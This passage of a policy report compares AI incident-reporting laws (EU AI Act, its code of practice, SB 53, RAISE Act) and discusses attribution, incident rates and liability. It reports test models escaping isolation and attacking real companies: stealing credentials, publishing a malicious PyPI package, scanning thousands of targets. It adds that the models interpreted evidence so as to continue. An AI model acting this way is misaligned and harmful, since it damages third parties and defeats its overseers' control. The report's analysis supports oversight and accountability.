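| EU AI Act, Art. 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes, if the harm is that serious |
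| EU code of practice | The same harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Only in a catastrophe |
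| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Only in a catastrophe |

The AI Act's reporting duty falls on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A separate rule, Article 73, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its deadline is 15 days, or two in urgent cases, according to Freshfields. Article 73 would rarely apply to a coding agent that a criminal misuses.

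The Act does not define "undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The five-day deadline for a cyberattack starts when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The model's role can be indirect, so a customer's attack on a third party counts.

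The first report under the code covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the model. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must add a root-cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguard that failed. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years. If a victim warns the developer before it deletes the attacker's prompts, the warning could therefore preserve them for years instead of days.

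The code covers cyberattacks, but the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention them. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, could argue that copying a customer database causes none of the harms the Act lists. A regulator could reply that data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so the breach is still a serious incident.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It lists four kinds of incident:

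- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), if it leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A customer's cyberattack can normally qualify only as a catastrophe. One incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the model must have contributed materially while acting without meaningful human oversight. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would not qualify, because nobody has reported harm on that scale and the operators reviewed the agent's work at important points. Under the EU code, a developer would probably have to report even a few successful intrusions by a spy agency within five days.

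The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, counted from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

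Both states also let members of the public report an incident, so a hospital could file a report itself. The state offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Two voluntary agreements add little to these duties. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of these steps defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which provides for shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines and that Google and Meta did not sign.

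### The test intrusions of 2026

Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day, 24 July. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left internet access open.

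In the most serious incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. They took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

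Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The earliest of these intrusions dated from April, and the first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. A fourth case, from January, turned up in August among transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. By September it had notified everyone affected.

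Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed Gemini entered three companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

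| Case | Who traced it to a developer's model | How the victim learned of the intrusion | What authorities were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI, by comparing evidence | Detected it | Hugging Face told the police; OpenAI told the AI Office |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | Detected it | OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, from its own records | Anthropic told the victims | Anthropic's July account mentions no report |

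Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that the intruder was another company's test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No reporting law revealed the developer's role in any of the three cases.

### Whether the developers owed a report

California law probably did not require Anthropic to file a report. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. Meta and Google probably did not have to report their cases either, unless someone was hurt or a model deceived its developer. OpenAI's case is less clear because its models exploited a software flaw to escape an isolated environment. A lawyer could argue that this was a "deceptive technique" against the developer, or that it was only a break-in.

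In the EU, developers' duty to report test incidents depends on whether the AI Act covers tests at all. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Testing "in real-world conditions" is not exempt, but that phrase describes deliberate trials, and most of the tests in these incidents reached the real world by accident. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers them, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

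The code supports the opposite reading, because its reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, including development, and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. On that reading, a model already on sale in Europe is still covered when its developer tests a copy with the safeguards off. A research model that its developer has never sold is much harder to bring under the rules. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that even the Hugging Face incident was reportable.

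If the code did apply to Anthropic's three July cases, the first report was due by 29 July, five days after the company identified them. The Commission could not enforce the rules for another four days, but it has since used its powers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesperson said it could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office had sent information requests to both companies, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

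Anthropic's notices may also have created reporting duties for the victims. If the Opus 4.7 runs copied personal data that the GDPR protects, the victim company had 72 hours to report the breach from when it learned of it, even though the intrusion was weeks or months old by then.

### From an incident to a faulty model

An investigator has to establish four separate claims to blame a model's developer, even if a report that names the model can make it look unsafe.

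| Claim | Evidence needed | Where the case usually breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker used this model | A provider's match on private details, malware that names the model, or transcripts from the attacker's machine | The provider has deleted the prompts or never had them |
| The model contributed materially | Records of which steps it carried out, and an estimate of what the attacker could have done without it | The attacker could have found the same script or advice elsewhere |
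| Its safeguards were weaker than they should have been | The safeguards in force that day, and the results of giving other models the same task | No agreed standard exists, and each request looked harmless |
| The developer knew, or should have known | Dated alerts, test results and warnings from victims | Only the developer holds most of them |

The claims depend on each other, so the chance of proving all four is small. If investigators could prove each claim in half the cases where they had proved the ones before it, they would prove all four in one case in 16.

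SB 53 contains a version of the material contribution test, which excludes harm from information that anyone could get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. Harm from a routine network-mapping script that a criminal got from a chatbot would probably fall under that exception, even if the criminal used the chatbot's output word for word.

Investigators can judge whether safeguards were too weak by comparing them with what the developer promised. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it. Testers can also put several models in the same situation and count how often each one causes harm. When Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

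Replays also showed that a single incident can mislead. In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, and now thinks the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. A developer's first report about what its model "believed" therefore supports a rating of "suspected" at most.

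The model may recognise a replay as a simulation, which is why Anthropic is cautious about its own percentages. Outsiders cannot run a replay without access to the exact version of the model. METR has wide access to transcripts and staff under its agreement with Anthropic for an independent investigation, but an ordinary victim could not get such access.

A developer's report should state which safeguards were switched on as well as the model's version, because the model's name is not enough to identify what failed. Anthropic's test copies ran without the classifiers that protect its public products, and the company found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. These cases are therefore evidence of poor test procedures and of how the models behave without those classifiers, but weak evidence that a customer could have done the same.

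Evidence of what a developer knew is mostly in its own files. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in documents it published with earlier models, but its pre-release checks did not reveal anything this severe. That record supports a claim that Anthropic knew of the tendency, but not that it knew how severe the behaviour could become. The evidence of prior knowledge is stronger for OpenAI, because a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious scanning two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

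A full report under the EU code would contain much of this evidence, but outsiders would not see it because the AI Office has to treat what it receives as confidential. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A company choosing between two models will not be able to tell from those totals which is safer.

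### Forty incidents against ten

Suppose an authority did publish the names, and model A, with 20 million users, appeared in 40 incidents, while model B, with 2 million users, appeared in 10. A would have 2 incidents per million users and B would have 5, but a newspaper would probably report that A is four times as dangerous.

A's provider also keeps better logs. Suppose it can identify its model in 80% of the attacks that used it, while B's provider can do so in only 20%. The true number of attacks is then about 40 / 0.8 = 50 for A and 10 / 0.2 = 50 for B. That is 2.5 attacks per million users for A and 25 for B.

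Total users may be the wrong basis for comparison, because most users never do anything that resembles an intrusion. If 5% of A's users run coding agents and half of B's do, each model has a million such users and 50 attacks per million of them.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 10 | A, by 4 times |
| Incidents per million users | 2 | 5 | B, by 2.5 times |
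| The same, corrected for attacks that the provider missed | 2.5 | 25 | B, by 10 times |
| Corrected attacks per million users of coding agents | 50 | 50 | Neither |

The 2.5-fold difference per user is also uncertain because it is based on only 10 and 40 incidents. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.25-fold to 5-fold, before allowing for any error in the logs. The correction for missed attacks is even less certain, since a provider can't easily know how many it missed.

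Even a perfect rate would not show how good a model's safeguards are, because attackers choose models that are cheap, capable or easy to reach with a stolen key. A capable model with strong safeguards may still attract more of them. A better measure is the share of malicious attempts that succeed. If 1,000 people try to use model A for an intrusion and 50 succeed, while 100 try with model B and 50 succeed, B's safeguards fail ten times as often. Calculating that share requires a common definition of a malicious attempt and records of refused requests, which only the provider has.

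### Companies that search find more

Developers must generally report an incident once they discover it or have reason to suspect it, so a company that never searches its records may never owe a report. Anthropic found six offending runs among its first 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A company with the same rate that checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 96% chance of finding none, and could then have truthfully said that it knew of no incidents.

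The AI Office's first known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both published detailed accounts, so other companies could conclude that silence is safer. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

The code partly addresses the problem by requiring companies that sign it to check police and media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report them. A victim's report to a developer could therefore start the developer's five-day reporting period, and a developer's notice to a victim can start the victim's own reporting period.

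An authority could require a developer to report how many sessions it searched, over what period, by what method and with what error rate. The authority could then see that finding no incidents in 1,000 transcripts is much weaker evidence about a model than finding four in 481 million. The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord could test the search by planting a few known cases in the records. The AI Office should send the same questions to developers that have reported nothing.

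### Open-weight models

SB 53 covers open-weight models trained with enough computing power, because making a model available to copy or modify counts as deploying it. But the developer has no logs from users' own machines, so it would usually learn of an attack only from a victim or an outside researcher.

In the BOSSAI case, the operator used local models with their refusals removed. Since anyone can remove the refusals, the relevant question is whether the developer should have released a model with those abilities, not whether the original model would have refused. The best evidence is a test of what the altered model can do that existing tools cannot. A single incident can help answer that question, but it can't establish how much the release added to attacks overall.

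Incident rates are nearly impossible to calculate for open-weight models, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and copies spread without the developer's knowledge. An authority should report open-weight cases separately instead of ranking open-weight models against hosted ones, whose providers can count users and refusals.

### Who should pay

Victims cannot sue under either state law. Attorneys general enforce both, and New York's law allows developers to argue that someone else caused the harm. Victims can still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove most of the four claims themselves.

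The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, will make it easier for European consumers to claim compensation for defects. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Consumers won't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital could not use it to recover the cost of an attack. Courts have yet to decide whether a model is defective because a criminal used it against somebody else.

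*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain harms even if it had been careful. It also proposes punitive damages in cases that could easily have been much worse. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let people sue developers under federal product-liability law.

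The argument for liability is that developers, unlike victims, can reduce the risk. A hospital has no control over a model's safeguards, yet it pays for the damage when they fail. A developer that expected to pay would have a reason to spend more on prevention. Lawsuits could also force companies to disclose records that the reporting laws keep confidential.

One argument against making developers liable is that a criminal chose to commit the attack, and other tools would often have worked just as well. Liability would also fall mostly on developers that keep good logs, because investigators can identify their models. Lawyers might then advise companies to keep fewer records and search them less. Attackers could switch to models from countries where victims cannot sue, leaving the number of attacks unchanged.

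These objections are weakest for the test intrusions, which involved no criminal. The developer or its partner ran the test, chose to switch off safeguards, failed to isolate the model and kept the transcripts. Strict liability would be fair in these cases and would cost little compared with training a model. To avoid punishing companies that look for incidents, a law could set lower damages for incidents that a developer finds and reports itself than for those that outsiders expose.

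When a customer uses a model in an attack, it would be more practical to penalise the developer for failures that an authority can prove from dated records, such as ignoring a victim's warning, deleting logs after a request to preserve them, or answering "no match" without searching. Proving these failures does not require estimating what the attacker could have done without the model.
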